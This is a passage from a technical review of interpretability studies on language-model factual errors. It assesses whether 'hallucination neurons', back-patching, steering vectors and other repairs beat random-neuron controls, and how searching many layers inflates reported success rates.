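contribution of neuron j = ‖h_j‖ / ‖h‖

Here h_j is the vector that neuron j adds, h is the output of the whole MLP, and the bars denote length. Each response yields two sets of contributions, one averaged over the answer tokens and one over all other tokens. A logistic regression learns to pick out the answer tokens of false responses from everything else, which discourages it from choosing neurons that are active in any answer or any text. It does so by minimising

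−Σ log P(correct label) + λ Σ_j |θ_j|

where θ_j is the weight on neuron j. The second term, the L1 penalty, makes every unit of weight costly, so a neuron keeps a nonzero weight only if it improves the predictions enough to pay for it. The neurons with positive weights are the H-Neurons. Mistral-7B has about 160 of them among some 459,000 neurons, and Llama-3.1-8B has about nine.

The choice of λ lets the intervention influence which neurons are selected. Gao and colleagues chose the λ that maximized the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons silenced. This is a sensible way to avoid neurons that the model needs for everything it does. But random neurons are not screened this way, so silencing them could do more harm than silencing the H-Neurons, even if the H-Neurons had no special connection with errors.

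### What the original random control tested

Gao and colleagues used random neurons only to judge detection. They trained a second classifier on as many random neurons as there were H-Neurons and tested both classifiers on equal numbers of true and false answers, so that guessing would score 50%. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, the H-Neuron classifier scored 78.4% and the random-neuron classifier 61.7%. Across the six models, the H-Neuron classifier scored 14 to 20 percentage points higher on TriviaQA.

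The H-Neurons also scored higher than random neurons in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B on questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, where the H-Neurons scored 43.1% and the random neurons 50.6%. On the same questions, random neurons in Mistral-7B scored 80.9%, so some errors are easy to detect from almost anywhere in the model.

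The interventions had no random-neuron control. Amplifying the H-Neurons generally made models more compliant, and suppressing them made models less so. General damage can't easily explain a trend in both directions, but without random neurons we can't tell how much of it is specific to the H-Neurons. Tripling the output of other neurons might also make a model more compliant, and Gao and colleagues suspect that the strongest settings pushed some models outside their normal range of activity.

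None of the compliance measures counts how many wrong factual answers become right. Gao and colleagues themselves write that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination effectively.

### Silencing the neurons on factual and medical questions

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, ran the missing comparison between H-Neurons and random neurons, with errors as the outcome. They selected H-Neurons separately in six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. They then scaled the activations of these neurons, and of neurons drawn uniformly at random, in three models on 200 new questions per domain.

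Silencing the H-Neurons raised the rate of wrong answers by 0.0019, or about a fifth of a percentage point (p = 0.316). Tripling their activations lowered it by 0.0006. With random neurons, the change was about zero at every strength. If all 3,600 model-question combinations counted equally, silencing the H-Neurons added about seven errors on balance.

The experiment was also fairly precise. If that p-value came from an ordinary paired t-test, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.2 to +0.6 percentage points, so an average effect as large as one point in either direction is unlikely. Larger effects in individual domains could still have cancelled out.

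The diagnosed and random neurons tied because neither had an effect. In Wang and Veitch's experiment with attention heads, many random sets tied with the diagnosed heads because both worked. A tie with no effect is weaker evidence against the diagnosis, since the intervention may have been too weak or other neurons may have compensated. But it rules out silencing these neurons as a useful repair, at least for these models and questions. Only the general-knowledge questions tested recall in the usual sense, while the finance questions, for instance, asked whether a statement was positive or negative.

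*Readable but Not Controllable* reports a closer comparison on medical questions, with four models and four datasets. The researchers ranked neurons by how well each one alone separated hallucinated from correct answers. They then steered the model at the layer where detection worked best and compared the targeted and control interventions on the same held-out questions. This comparison is necessary to support a claim about location.

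Intervening on the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on average, and intervening on random neurons changed it by 0.008, two-thirds as much. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. The selected neurons may have a slight advantage, but it is probably smaller than 0.01. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests.

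Some of those 16 tests had little chance of detecting an advantage for the selected neurons. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B gave only 89 hallucinated answers out of 4,992, so the held-out fifth would have contained about 18. The researchers therefore put more trust in the datasets with more errors, where the selected neurons had no advantage either. They also found that stronger steering did not make correct answers more likely, which is some evidence that the intervention didn't fail merely because it was weak.

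### Neurons for fabricated citations

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, reached a more favourable conclusion about specific neurons. They asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for academic references from memory and checked each reference's title, authors, year, venue (journal or conference) and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication).

For each part, they selected neurons using an L1 penalty with a small L2 term, which penalizes the square of each weight. They repeated the selection on 20 random halves of the data and kept only the neurons selected more than 60% of the time. No neuron met this threshold when they shuffled the labels, so the link between the selected neurons and errors is unlikely to be an artifact of the selection procedure.

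They then silenced the neurons for each part and had the model write new references. As a control, they silenced random neurons, and the table gives the average over five of these trials.

| Part of the reference | Diagnosed neurons | Accuracy, no intervention | Accuracy, diagnosed neurons silenced | Accuracy, random neurons silenced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 224 | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
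| Authors | 78 | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 129 | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 51 | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 30 | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Chen and colleagues emphasise that silencing the diagnosed neurons beat silencing random ones in four of the five parts, and by 8.6 points on average over all five. But compared with leaving the model unchanged, it improved accuracy by an average of only 1.0 point. The other 7.6 points come from accuracy the model lost when the researchers silenced random neurons. Subtracting the effect of a harmful control can therefore make a repair look large when it corrects hardly anything.

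That much damage is surprising, because even 224 neurons would be only about one in 8,000 of the model's total, and Vaddi and Vaddi saw no effect from silencing random neurons. A single unusually damaging random set could explain it. If four of the five sets had done nothing and the fifth had reduced title accuracy to zero, the average would have been 61%, close to the reported 59.9%. Such a collapse might not affect the format of the references. When Chen and colleagues quadrupled the activations of the title neurons, title accuracy fell to 4.7%, although 99% of the outputs in the amplification experiments still had the required structure. Separate results for the five random sets would show whether one set caused most of the drop.

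The control also has only one row of results, so it can't match the size of all five diagnosed sets, which range from 30 to 224 neurons. The p-value for the advantage over random neurons, 0.062, comes from a test that treats the parts of the reference as the sample. With one part tied and four favouring the diagnosed neurons, this is the smallest p-value the test can give. Unlike a permutation test, it does not use the variation between random sets.

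The gains for titles and authors, 6.5 and 6.2 points, are the best evidence that silencing these neurons helps. Each condition used only about 100 references, so each gain is six or seven references, little more than one standard error. The model also wrote new references each time, so it may have cited better-known papers instead of correcting the details of those it cited before.

The experiment also measured how silencing each set of neurons affected the other parts of the reference, which provides another useful control. Silencing the title neurons raised year accuracy to 54.5%, whereas silencing the year neurons lowered it to 46.5%. For years, venues and DOIs, silencing at least one set diagnosed for a different part worked better than silencing the set diagnosed for that part. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that each set drives errors in its own part, though small samples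 may explain some of it.

Quadrupling each set's activations lowered accuracy on its own part in all five cases, which makes amplification look more convincing. But quadrupling the title neurons also reduced author accuracy to zero and year accuracy to 10.6%, which suggests general damage. Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison.

### Why the selected neurons are not unique

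When two neurons are active at the same times, an L1 penalty does little to determine which one the classifier selects. If neurons 1 and 2 have identical activity, the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights, θ₁ + θ₂. If the best sum is 1, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all predict equally well and all have an L1 penalty of 1. With real neurons, one usually predicts slightly better on the training data, perhaps by luck, and may receive all the weight, but changing a few of the training questions can reverse the choice.

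An L2 penalty resolves the tie by splitting the weight between the two neurons, because the penalty is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for an even split and 1² + 0² = 1 for putting all the weight on one neuron. If the neurons with the largest L2 weights differ from those that L1 selects, the L1 selection probably contains arbitrary representatives of larger groups.

Cavus and colleagues included this comparison in a five-step protocol, which they applied to H-Neurons in Gemma 3 4B. They identified the neurons separately on TriviaQA, on biomedical questions (BioASQ) and on questions people typed into a search engine (NQ-Open). Several steps measure the overlap between two sets of neurons with the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.

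| Step | Grounds for concern | Result in Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correlate each selected neuron with all unselected ones | More than about 30% have a correlation above 0.7 with another neuron | 19 of 22 (86%) |
| 2. Repeat the selection on resampled data | Average Jaccard index below 0.7 | 0.47, 0.69 and 0.45 on the three datasets |
| 3. Compare the L1 selection with the top L2 neurons | Overlap below 50% | 10%, 25% and 0% |
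| 4. Intervene on random neurons from the same layers | Random neurons have a similar effect | Discussed below |
| 5. Repeat the selection on other datasets and models | Average Jaccard index near zero | 0.29, 0.08 and 0 for the three pairs of datasets |

The thresholds are rules of thumb, as Cavus and colleagues acknowledge, but the results of the second and third steps fall short of them on every dataset. The first step would be easier to interpret with its own random control. If most neurons in the model have a close match somewhere, the 86% figure describes the model as a whole rather than the H-Neurons in particular, though it would still mean that the selected neurons are replaceable.

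In the fifth step, too, different neurons evidently carried much the same signal. The neurons selected on BioASQ and those selected on NQ-Open did not overlap, yet a classifier trained on NQ-Open detected errors on BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.81. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random wrong answer above a random right one, so guessing would give 0.5.

The signal does not extend to every kind of error. When Vaddi and Vaddi moved classifiers between their six more varied domains, the average AUROC fell from 0.783 to 0.563. A classifier trained on one model's code errors scored only 0.210 on moral questions, so it usually ranked right answers as more suspect than wrong ones.

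Even the definition of a neuron's activity can change which neurons are selected. *Readable but Not Controllable* compared a ranking based on contributions to the MLP's output with one based on raw activations. Detection was almost equally good with both, but their top 50 lists shared only one to four neurons, depending on the model.

This redundancy also explains how random neurons can nearly match selected ones in detection. If every neuron carried the same weak signal with independent noise, averaging k of them would improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √k. A hundred such neurons would be as informative as one neuron with ten times the signal. Real neurons share some of their noise, so the improvement eventually stops. In the four models tested on medical questions, 500 random neurons from a single layer had AUROCs of 0.763 to 0.859, compared with 0.767 to 0.863 for the best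 selected sets.

### What random neurons did in the protocol's fourth step

In the fourth step, Cavus and colleagues multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by 0 or 2 and compared the resulting accuracy with that of the untouched model. They tested Gemma on TriviaQA and MedGemma, its medical version, on BioASQ, using 500 held-out questions and five random seeds for each.

| Model | H-Neurons | No intervention | H-Neurons silenced | H-Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
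|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B | 7 | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

It is not entirely clear what the last column measures, because Cavus and colleagues do not state the factor by which they multiplied the control neurons. They describe these as random neurons from the same layers, with the same number in each layer. The factor was presumably 0, which would match the silencing of the H-Neurons. A factor of 1 would leave the model unchanged, so the column would repeat the result without intervention, apart from sampling noise.

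On this reading, silencing the H-Neurons in Gemma lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and silencing random neurons lowered it by 1.4. The random drop was therefore 58% as large, which leaves a net effect of 1.0 point, or five questions in 500.

Silencing MedGemma's H-Neurons lowered accuracy by 0.9 points, while silencing random neurons raised it by 1.8. Since a random set can shift accuracy by 1.8 points, a shift of 0.9 is not unusual in size, even though it went in the opposite direction.

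Cavus and colleagues conclude that random neurons do not reproduce the effect. Their significance tests (p < 0.001 for Gemma, p = 0.026 for MedGemma) can't support this conclusion because they compare silencing the H-Neurons to no intervention. Their only evidence about random neurons is the averages in the last column, which have no measure of spread.

The intervention on the H-Neurons failed as a repair, regardless of what happened with the random neurons. If the H-Neurons caused errors, silencing them should have raised accuracy, but it lowered accuracy in both models. Doubling them also lowered it. This may be because the neurons serve some useful function that any disturbance harms. Cavus and colleagues did not test the models' other abilities after the intervention, so they could not rule out general damage.

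The scoring allows another explanation, because it counts an explicit refusal as incorrect. Gao and colleagues believe that H-Neurons make a model more willing to answer. If so, silencing them should produce more replies like "I don't know". Such a reply scores the same as a wrong answer and worse than a right one, so silencing the neurons could lower accuracy even if it made the model more honest about its ignorance. Scoring answers as right, wrong or declined would distinguish this effect from ordinary damage.

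### Detecting an error and controlling it

A classifier can detect errors using any signal that accompanies them, but an intervention has to change something that causes them. Suppose a neuron responds to obscure names. Its activity will predict wrong answers because models store fewer facts about obscure people, but silencing it will not add missing facts such as their birthplaces.

The contribution score widens this gap because it measures the length of the vector a neuron adds but not its direction. Two neurons can contribute equally on the same questions while one pushes the model towards the right answer and the other pushes it away. A classifier that uses only their contributions can't distinguish them, and it may select the one whose removal does harm. The score for knowledge neurons measures an effect on the answer, which may be why silencing those neurons changed probabilities much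 more reliably.

When many neurons carry the same signal, a classifier can detect it from a few of them, but silencing those few leaves the rest in place. A null result from silencing nine neurons therefore doesn't rule out a larger group that influences errors. Showing that such a group exists would require silencing many more of the correlated neurons together and comparing the result with silencing equally large random sets that are just as active.

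*NeuroActiSep* (2026) describes very small sets of neurons that help detect factual hallucinations, but its researchers state that they ran no interventions and have not established that these neurons cause or prevent errors.

Experiments on whole activation patterns, rather than single neurons, support the same conclusion. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) studies probes that detect corrupted values, such as a wrong unit or an off-by-one number, while a model works on a problem. Replacing the corrupted value cut the probes' alarm rate from 96–100% to 32–39%. Accuracy did not rise in proportion, so the state the probes detected was not necessarily the immediate cause of the wrong answers.

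A signal can matter to a model's computation without offering a way to correct its errors. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied medical questions and erased the direction in a model's activations from which a probe could predict whether the model would fail. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, and the drop was specific to that direction, which is evidence that the signal was entangled with how the model answered. Steering by a fixed amount along such directions still failed to correct the errors.

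The choice of questions may also make H-Neurons look less useful for control than they are. Gao et al. and Cavus et al. both trained their classifiers on questions that the model got wrong in all ten attempts. This gives clean labels but over-represents facts that the model never learned, which no change to a neuron's activity can retrieve. Questions that a model answers correctly only on some attempts, or only with some wordings, would be a better test, because the model has learned those facts but sometimes fails to produce them.

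## Repairs of genuine recall failures and the number of places tried

Several studies come close to testing repairs on facts that a model has learned but sometimes fails to produce. Their interventions corrected many answers, but the highest success rates come from trying hundreds of places on each question and counting the question as corrected if an intervention at any one of them worked. Few of these studies measured how often random changes would also have corrected the answers.

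### Copying a later state into an earlier layer

Biran and colleagues built 82,020 two-step questions from Wikidata, an open database of facts. One example is "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?" They dropped questions that a model could answer by a shortcut, for instance if it gave Yoko Ono as "the spouse of 'Imagine'" with no mention of a performer. They then looked for questions that a model got wrong even though it correctly gave John Lennon as the song's performer and Yoko Ono as his spouse when asked separately.

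To see when a model works out the first step, they copied its internal state at "Imagine" into a second prompt that made the model describe what the state represented. This recovered the intermediate answer, John Lennon, in 41% to 78% of cases, mostly from early layers. They took this as support for their suspicion that failing models often identify Lennon too late.

The evidence for a delay is mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate answer first appeared at layer 11.9 on average when the model failed and at layer 8.9 when it succeeded. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier when the model failed.

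Their repair, back-patching, copies the state at one token from a later layer into an earlier one. The token was either the end of the first step ("Imagine") or the last token of the prompt. A question counted as corrected if any pair of layers led to the right answer.

| Model | Possible layer pairs | Wrong answers tested | Corrected, end of first step | Corrected, last token | Chance per try that would match the last-token rate |
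|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 496 | 351 | 41.0% | 42.5% | 0.11% |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 780 | 413 | 32.4% | 36.1% | 0.06% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 496 | 371 | 38.8% | 47.2% | 0.13% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 3,160 | 595 | 57.3% | 57.8% | 0.03% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 202 | 66.3% | 56.4% | 0.17% |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 372 | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.15% |

Pythia 6.9B had the highest rate, 66.3%, although on average it had no delay to repair. Back-patching also kept every originally correct answer correct, but by the same lenient standard, under which an answer counts as kept if patching at just one pair of layers leaves it correct. The result therefore doesn't show how many correct answers a typical back-patch would make wrong.

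Biran and colleagues did not compare back-patching against random vectors, copies at unrelated tokens or newly sampled answers, but they did map which pairs of layers worked. At the last token, copies from upper layers into lower ones worked best, as their diagnosis predicts. At the end of the first step, copies into the highest layers hardly ever worked, but this is a weak contrast because few layers remain for any change to take effect.

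### How the number of tries inflates success

If each try has an independent chance p of correcting the answer, the chance that at least one of n tries does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 2% chance of success, at least one of 50 independent tries will succeed in about 64% of cases (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). The last column of the table applies this formula in reverse to find the chance per try that would produce the reported rate. For LLaMA 2 7B, 496 independent tries with a 0.11% chance each would match the reported 42.5%. If the answer is a country and the model outputs the wrong one, a disturbance that merely changes the output to another country could easily be right that often, about one time in a thousand.

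Real tries are correlated, though. Neighbouring layers hold similar states, so if one copy fails, the next will probably fail too. Questions also differ in difficulty. On some, the model is so close to the right answer that almost any disturbance will make it answer correctly, while on others nothing helps. Suppose one question in ten has a 20% chance of being corrected per try and the rest have none. The average is still 2%, but 50 tries would correct only 10% of the questions instead of 64%.

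We therefore can't use the formula to work out how much of back-patching's success is due to chance. To find out, researchers would have to give the rival method the same number of tries. For 496 pairs of layers, they could insert 496 random vectors of matching length in the same places, or sample 496 answers from the unedited model, and again count a question as corrected if any answer is right. Back-patching might well do better than the rival method, but the published rates aren't enough to show whether it would.

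An arithmetic experiment by Mehrafarin and colleagues illustrates both how trying many places inflates the success rate and how the tries are correlated. They copied states from step-by-step runs into direct-answer runs. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, at least one copy produced the right answer for 99.5% of 1,319 problems. A written solution of 150 tokens has about 2,400 places to copy from, and a typical copy worked about a quarter of the time. At that rate, 18 or 19 independent tries would be enough to reach 99.5%. But no copy worked for six of the problems, which would practically never happen if the tries were independent.

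### Fixing the location in advance

Researchers can avoid the search problem by choosing the repair location on one set of questions and testing it on another. The repair and its random control then each get one try per test question.

In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) used one fixed pair of layers in LLaMA 2 7B, copying from layer 15 into layer 8. They trained a classifier to choose which tokens to patch, and it chose nearly all of them. Accuracy on two-step questions rose from 18.45% to 23.63%, a net gain of about 53 questions, or 6% of the roughly 835 the model had got wrong. Asking the model to reason in steps brought accuracy to 27.44%. The researchers ran no random-vector control. The classifier also seems to have been trained on the same 1,024 questions, although a classifier that patches almost everything has little room to memorise answers.

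Comparing this 6% directly with the 42.5% for any pair of layers would be unfair. Jan and colleagues did not restrict their questions to those whose separate facts the model knew, so many of the model's errors in their study may have been impossible to repair.

Li and colleagues tested a similar method on questions whose separate facts the model could recall. In LLaMA-2-7B, they copied the last token's state from layer 12 into layer 4. They chose this pair of layers because it raised the right answer's probability most. That probability more than doubled on average, but the wrong answer's probability rose too. The share of questions on which the right answer was more probable than the wrong one fell from 59.5% to 53.0%.

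These results suggest that back-patching at a fixed location repairs far less than the any-pair rates imply. Chance successes may account for the difference, or the best layers may vary from question to question. Researchers could distinguish these explanations with a rule that picks the layers from the diagnosis without using the right answer, such as always copying from the first layer where the intermediate answer can be read.

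A fixed location can also work well. In the arithmetic experiment, the best single combination of layer and relative position recovered 71% to 80% of the problems when the model had room for a long answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues chose that combination using the same problems, which inflates the results a little. A follow-up, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), copies from only three late layers and trains probes to distinguish states that recover the right answer from those that don't. If such probes work on new problems, they could choose a state without checking each result against the answer key.

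Trying many places inflates a repair's measured success more when the search is repeated for each question. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) studies models that take images as input and have trouble recalling facts about what the images show. Its repair inserts MLP activations from the original language model into the early layers. The researchers tried several ranges of layers and reported the best, choosing once for each model. The best of a few averages is only slightly inflated, whereas a new choice for every question would count the luckiest result for each one. The best range was also fairly similar in every model, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

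### Editing the layers that should combine two facts

CREME, Li and colleagues' repair of the Dupin question, edits attention weights. In their main experiments the edit covered six neighbouring layers, although its target is usually described as only layers 18 and 19.

LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy rose from 6.3% to 18.3% on reworded versions of the edited questions, a net correction of about 13% of the errors. It rose from 29.9% to 38.3% on questions that shared the first step but asked for something else.

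A more favourable measure is how often the right answer was more probable than the model's earlier wrong one. For the sentences used to make the edits, this share rose from 59.5% to 87.5%. The starting figure is high for a set of errors. Li and colleagues identified the errors with questions but made the edits with sentences to complete, so the model may already have been doing better on some of those sentences.

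As a control for location, they also edited layers 5, 10, 23 and 29, all of which worked much less well than layer 19. This is useful evidence, but with only four alternatives, the p-value can't be below 0.2. The comparison also largely repeats the diagnosis, because they chose the layers by temporarily inserting an output from the simpler question and seeing where it helped most, and the edit makes that insertion permanent.

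The study used a random control in the diagnosis but not in the repair. When the researchers erased traces of the intermediate answer from layers 15 to 20, the right final answer became less probable, while erasing random words had almost no effect. A good control for the repair would be to insert an output recorded on an unrelated question, which would show how much of the gain depends on what the inserted vector contains.

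Li and colleagues also compared CREME with ROME in OpenAlpaca-3B. ROME edited an MLP in layer 5 and, unlike CREME, needed to be given the right answer. It made that answer more probable than the wrong one for 98.0% of the edited sentences, compared with 95.3% for CREME. On rewordings, CREME did better, with 70.5% compared with 62.5% for ROME. Success on the edited sentence is therefore almost no evidence about location. Success on rewordings may be better evidence, but the two methods also differ in other ways.

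### Missing knowledge and failed selection

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, diagnosed errors on single facts. They converted each MLP's output at the subject's last token into a ranking of possible next words. If the right answer did not reach the top 1% in any layer, they called the error an enrichment failure, meaning that the MLPs had retrieved too little about the subject. Otherwise they called it an extraction failure, meaning that the attention heads had not selected the right answer from what the MLPs retrieved. Extraction failures made up 77.9% of errors in Llama-2 and 32.7% in GPT-J.

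To test this, they added random noise to the subject's tokens and kept the noise that made the model rank the right answer above its wrong one. Swapping single states between the noised run and the original run suggested that enrichment failures arise in lower-layer MLPs and extraction failures in upper-layer attention.

This procedure also gives a rough estimate of how often random noise reverses the model's preference, at 14% of tries on enrichment failures and 55% on extraction failures. A third answer may still come first, so these are not correction rates. The stated cut-off would also accept noise that left the wrong answer up to 2.7 times as probable as the right one. Even so, the rates are so far above 0.1% that chance is a serious alternative explanation for any repair found by searching hundreds of places.

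The repair by Yu and colleagues is a form of fine-tuning that minimises

L = L_ordinary − λ [ Σ log p_MLP(right) + Σ log ( p_att(right) / p_att(wrong) ) ]

where L_ordinary is the usual training loss and λ sets the weight of the added terms. The first sum runs over a chosen range of MLPs and the second over a chosen range of attention blocks. Each probability comes from converting that component's output directly into next words. The training therefore pushes the MLPs to produce the right answer and the attention blocks to prefer it to the model's own wrong one.

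After repair training on questions they had got wrong, three models correctly answered 44% to 50% of reworded versions, 3.7 to 11.2 percentage points more than after ordinary fine-tuning. They also kept 89% to 96% of their originally correct answers. The other baselines were a five-example prompt, an editing method and a change to how the model picks its words.

The main experiments don't include a comparison with randomly chosen layers. Ordinary fine-tuning is not a substitute, because it lacks the added loss terms and doesn't use the wrong answer. Applying the same loss to other ranges of layers would show whether the diagnosis helped. Since the training supplies the right answers, a correct response afterwards may reflect new learning instead of restored recall.

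### Recall across languages

A fact that a model can recall in English but not in Japanese offers a cleaner test. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.2-3B about ten kinds of facts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and it answered 21.3% of the questions correctly. They converted the model's internal states into candidate words and found that the right answer tends to appear in English around layer 21 and only later in the language of the question.

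In 21.7% of the errors, the right English answer was present at layer 21 but the model failed to translate it, and in the rest it was absent. However, 123 of the 508 correct answers also showed no right English answer at that layer, either because the model reached the answer without going through English or because the method failed to detect the English answer.

Lu and colleagues added two vectors to the residual stream at the last token. One is the average state on translation prompts minus the average state on factual questions. At layer 21, it raised the share of correct English answers that the model translated correctly from 39.56% to 67.74%. The other is the average state on prompts that include five worked examples, and it strengthens recall from layer 3. Together, the vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19.04 points and corrected, on net, about a quarter of the errors. The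 largest gain in a single language was 37.6 points.

This design avoids two common problems. The researchers chose the layers and strengths on validation questions and measured the effect on different questions, so they didn't search for the settings that worked best on each one. And both vectors are averages over many languages and kinds of facts, so they can't contain the answer to a particular question.

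The researchers also checked whether the repair works through the components they had diagnosed. Before the repair, switching off the five attention heads most important for English recall made little difference to failed questions. After the repair, it lowered performance significantly, which suggests that the vectors had made the model use those heads again. The comparison needs two controls, one that switches off five random heads and one that uses random vectors of the same length as the real ones. The random vectors would be particularly informative because the translation vector sometimes replaced nonsense in the model's candidate words with a sensible answer, and other disturbances might do that too.

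### A state taken from another fact

*Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) has the most complete set of controls. The researchers used ordinary fine-tuning to teach Pythia-410M the capitals of fictional countries, without choosing in advance where the facts would be stored. The model completed "The capital of X is" correctly 99.5% of the time but always failed on "- Capital of X:". They then replaced the hidden state just before the answer in the failing form. The results with real hidden states are for layer 4.

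| Replacement | Accuracy in the failing form |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| State from the working form, same fact | 96.3% |
| State from the working form, different capital | 95.1% |
| State from a question about a currency | 94.6% |
| State from a question about a population | 92.8% |
| Random vector of the same length | No recovery |
| State replaced at the country's name instead | No recovery |

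Random vectors restored nothing, so even a search over every layer is unlikely to have produced this result by luck. The rows with states from other facts are the most informative. These states can't contain the missing capital, so the model must have retrieved it from its own weights. The failing form lacked a general signal to retrieve the answer.

Part of that signal is superficial. At layer 4, a state with no country in it restored 73.4% accuracy, mainly by carrying over the final word "is". By layer 6, such a state restored only 2%, while states that involved a country still restored 70% to 78%. The models were also small, and the training itself created the failure. Jang and colleagues note that their account does not explain every failure to retrieve a fact.

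### Restored recall or more computation

Back-patching adds computation as well as moving information to another layer. A state copied from layer 15 into layer 8 passes through about seven layers a second time. Jan and colleagues patched nearly every token, so they were in effect running a deeper model, and they suggest the extra computation as one reason for the improvement. Biran and colleagues likewise describe back-patching as giving the model more layers to finish its computation.

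Extra depth can help even when a model has not failed to recall a fact. *Back Attention* (2025) gave a one-layer transformer a way to attend to its own later states. The modified model performed about as well on arithmetic as a two-layer transformer and much better than an ordinary one-layer one. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) offers a different explanation for two-step questions, in which the early layers recall the needed facts too weakly and the copied state strengthens them. A corrected answer is consistent with all of these explanations.

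In the arithmetic experiment, the copied states seem to have worked largely by getting LLaMA 3.1 8B to write out its reasoning despite the instruction not to. When a copied state led the model to write out full reasoning, its answer was right 62.5% of the time. When the model gave only a final answer despite the copying, it was right 10.8% of the time, only slightly above the 8.7% it scored without copying.

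Changing the location of extra computation while holding its amount constant can help separate recall from computation. Jan and colleagues did this on 128 questions by always copying five layers back. Accuracy peaked when they copied from layers 10 to 12 and fell on either side, so extra layers alone don't explain the result. But some layers may tolerate repetition better than others. Repeating the test on single-step questions would help, because a benefit specific to combining two facts should not appear there.

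The opposite control supplies the missing information without any extra layers. For the "Imagine" question, researchers could take the state for "John Lennon" from an early layer of the direct question about his spouse and insert it at the same layer of the two-step question. If this corrected as many answers as back-patching, the late arrival of the name would be enough to explain the errors. If it corrected far fewer, the extra computation would probably account for much of back-patching's success.

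## Tests on facts planted at a known location

If an intervention works as well at random components as at the diagnosed ones, either the diagnosis was wrong or the location doesn't matter for that intervention. Experiments on ordinary models can't easily separate these explanations, because nobody knows where such a model stores a given fact. Some researchers have therefore planted facts at known locations by choosing certain weights, freezing the rest, and training the model on new facts until it has memorised them. They can then test whether a localization method finds the chosen weights, and whether an intervention works better there than elsewhere.

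Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran the best-controlled test so far in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*. They trained models to forget planted facts and found that updating the true location worked no better than updating a random one. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a conclusion more favourable to localization in *LACUNA*. They found that email addresses were harder to recover after being removed from the right weights, but they did not try the same removal at random weights. Both studies removed facts rather than repairing failed recall.

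### Whether localization methods find planted facts

A convenient place to plant a fact is in an MLP's value vectors, the fixed vectors that its neurons add to the residual stream:

MLP output = Σ_i m_i v_i

where m_i is the activation of neuron i and v_i is its value vector. Training v_i changes what the neuron adds to the stream, but not which inputs activate it.

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted sentences this way to test localization methods. They took models trained on older text and 156 sentences defining things that became known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they used a separate copy of the model, chose 1% or 0.1% of the neurons at random from all layers, and trained only those neurons' value vectors until the model had almost memorised the sentence. Each localization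 method then selected the same number of neurons. The table shows the share of the trained neurons that each method found, as a range over the models.

| How the method ranks neurons | 0.1% of vectors trained | 1% of vectors trained |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask with nearly on-or-off values | 46.4–56.4% | 29.7–49.5% |
| Learned mask with an L1 penalty | 35.4–58.9% | 19.3–48.1% |
| Silencing one neuron at a time | 14.3–54.1% | 4.1–24.9% |
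| The score used to find knowledge neurons | 13.8–53.5% | 4.3–20.5% |
| Size of the neuron's contribution | 7.5–34.0% | 2.1–7.9% |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The best methods learn a mask over all neurons together, searching for a small set that still lets the model recite the sentence. They found about half of the trained neurons when few had been trained, hundreds of times more than chance. The true success rate may be higher, because some of the trained neurons may not have helped the model memorise anything, and skipping those still counts as a miss.

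The same methods also performed well on text that the models had memorised in ordinary training. Chang and colleagues silenced 0.5% of the neurons in nearly every layer of Pythia-6.9B and measured how many tokens of a memorised passage the model still got right. Silencing the neurons chosen by the best method lowered accuracy by 57.7 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for random neurons. Silencing the neurons with the largest contributions lowered it by 26.8 points, so much of the gap between the best method and random neurons probably comes from silencing highly active neurons. Silencing the best method's neurons also lowered accuracy on other memorised passages by 14.7 points, so those neurons weren't specific to the passage.

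The methods ranked much the same on planted text as on naturally memorised text, which is some reason to trust planted text as a test of localization. But Chang and colleagues planted text only to score the methods, and did not compare interventions at the planted weights with interventions elsewhere.

### Forgetting at diagnosed and random locations

Lee and colleagues made that comparison for unlearning, which means training a model to forget certain facts while keeping others. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, and tried to make LLaMA-3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B forget a tenth of them.

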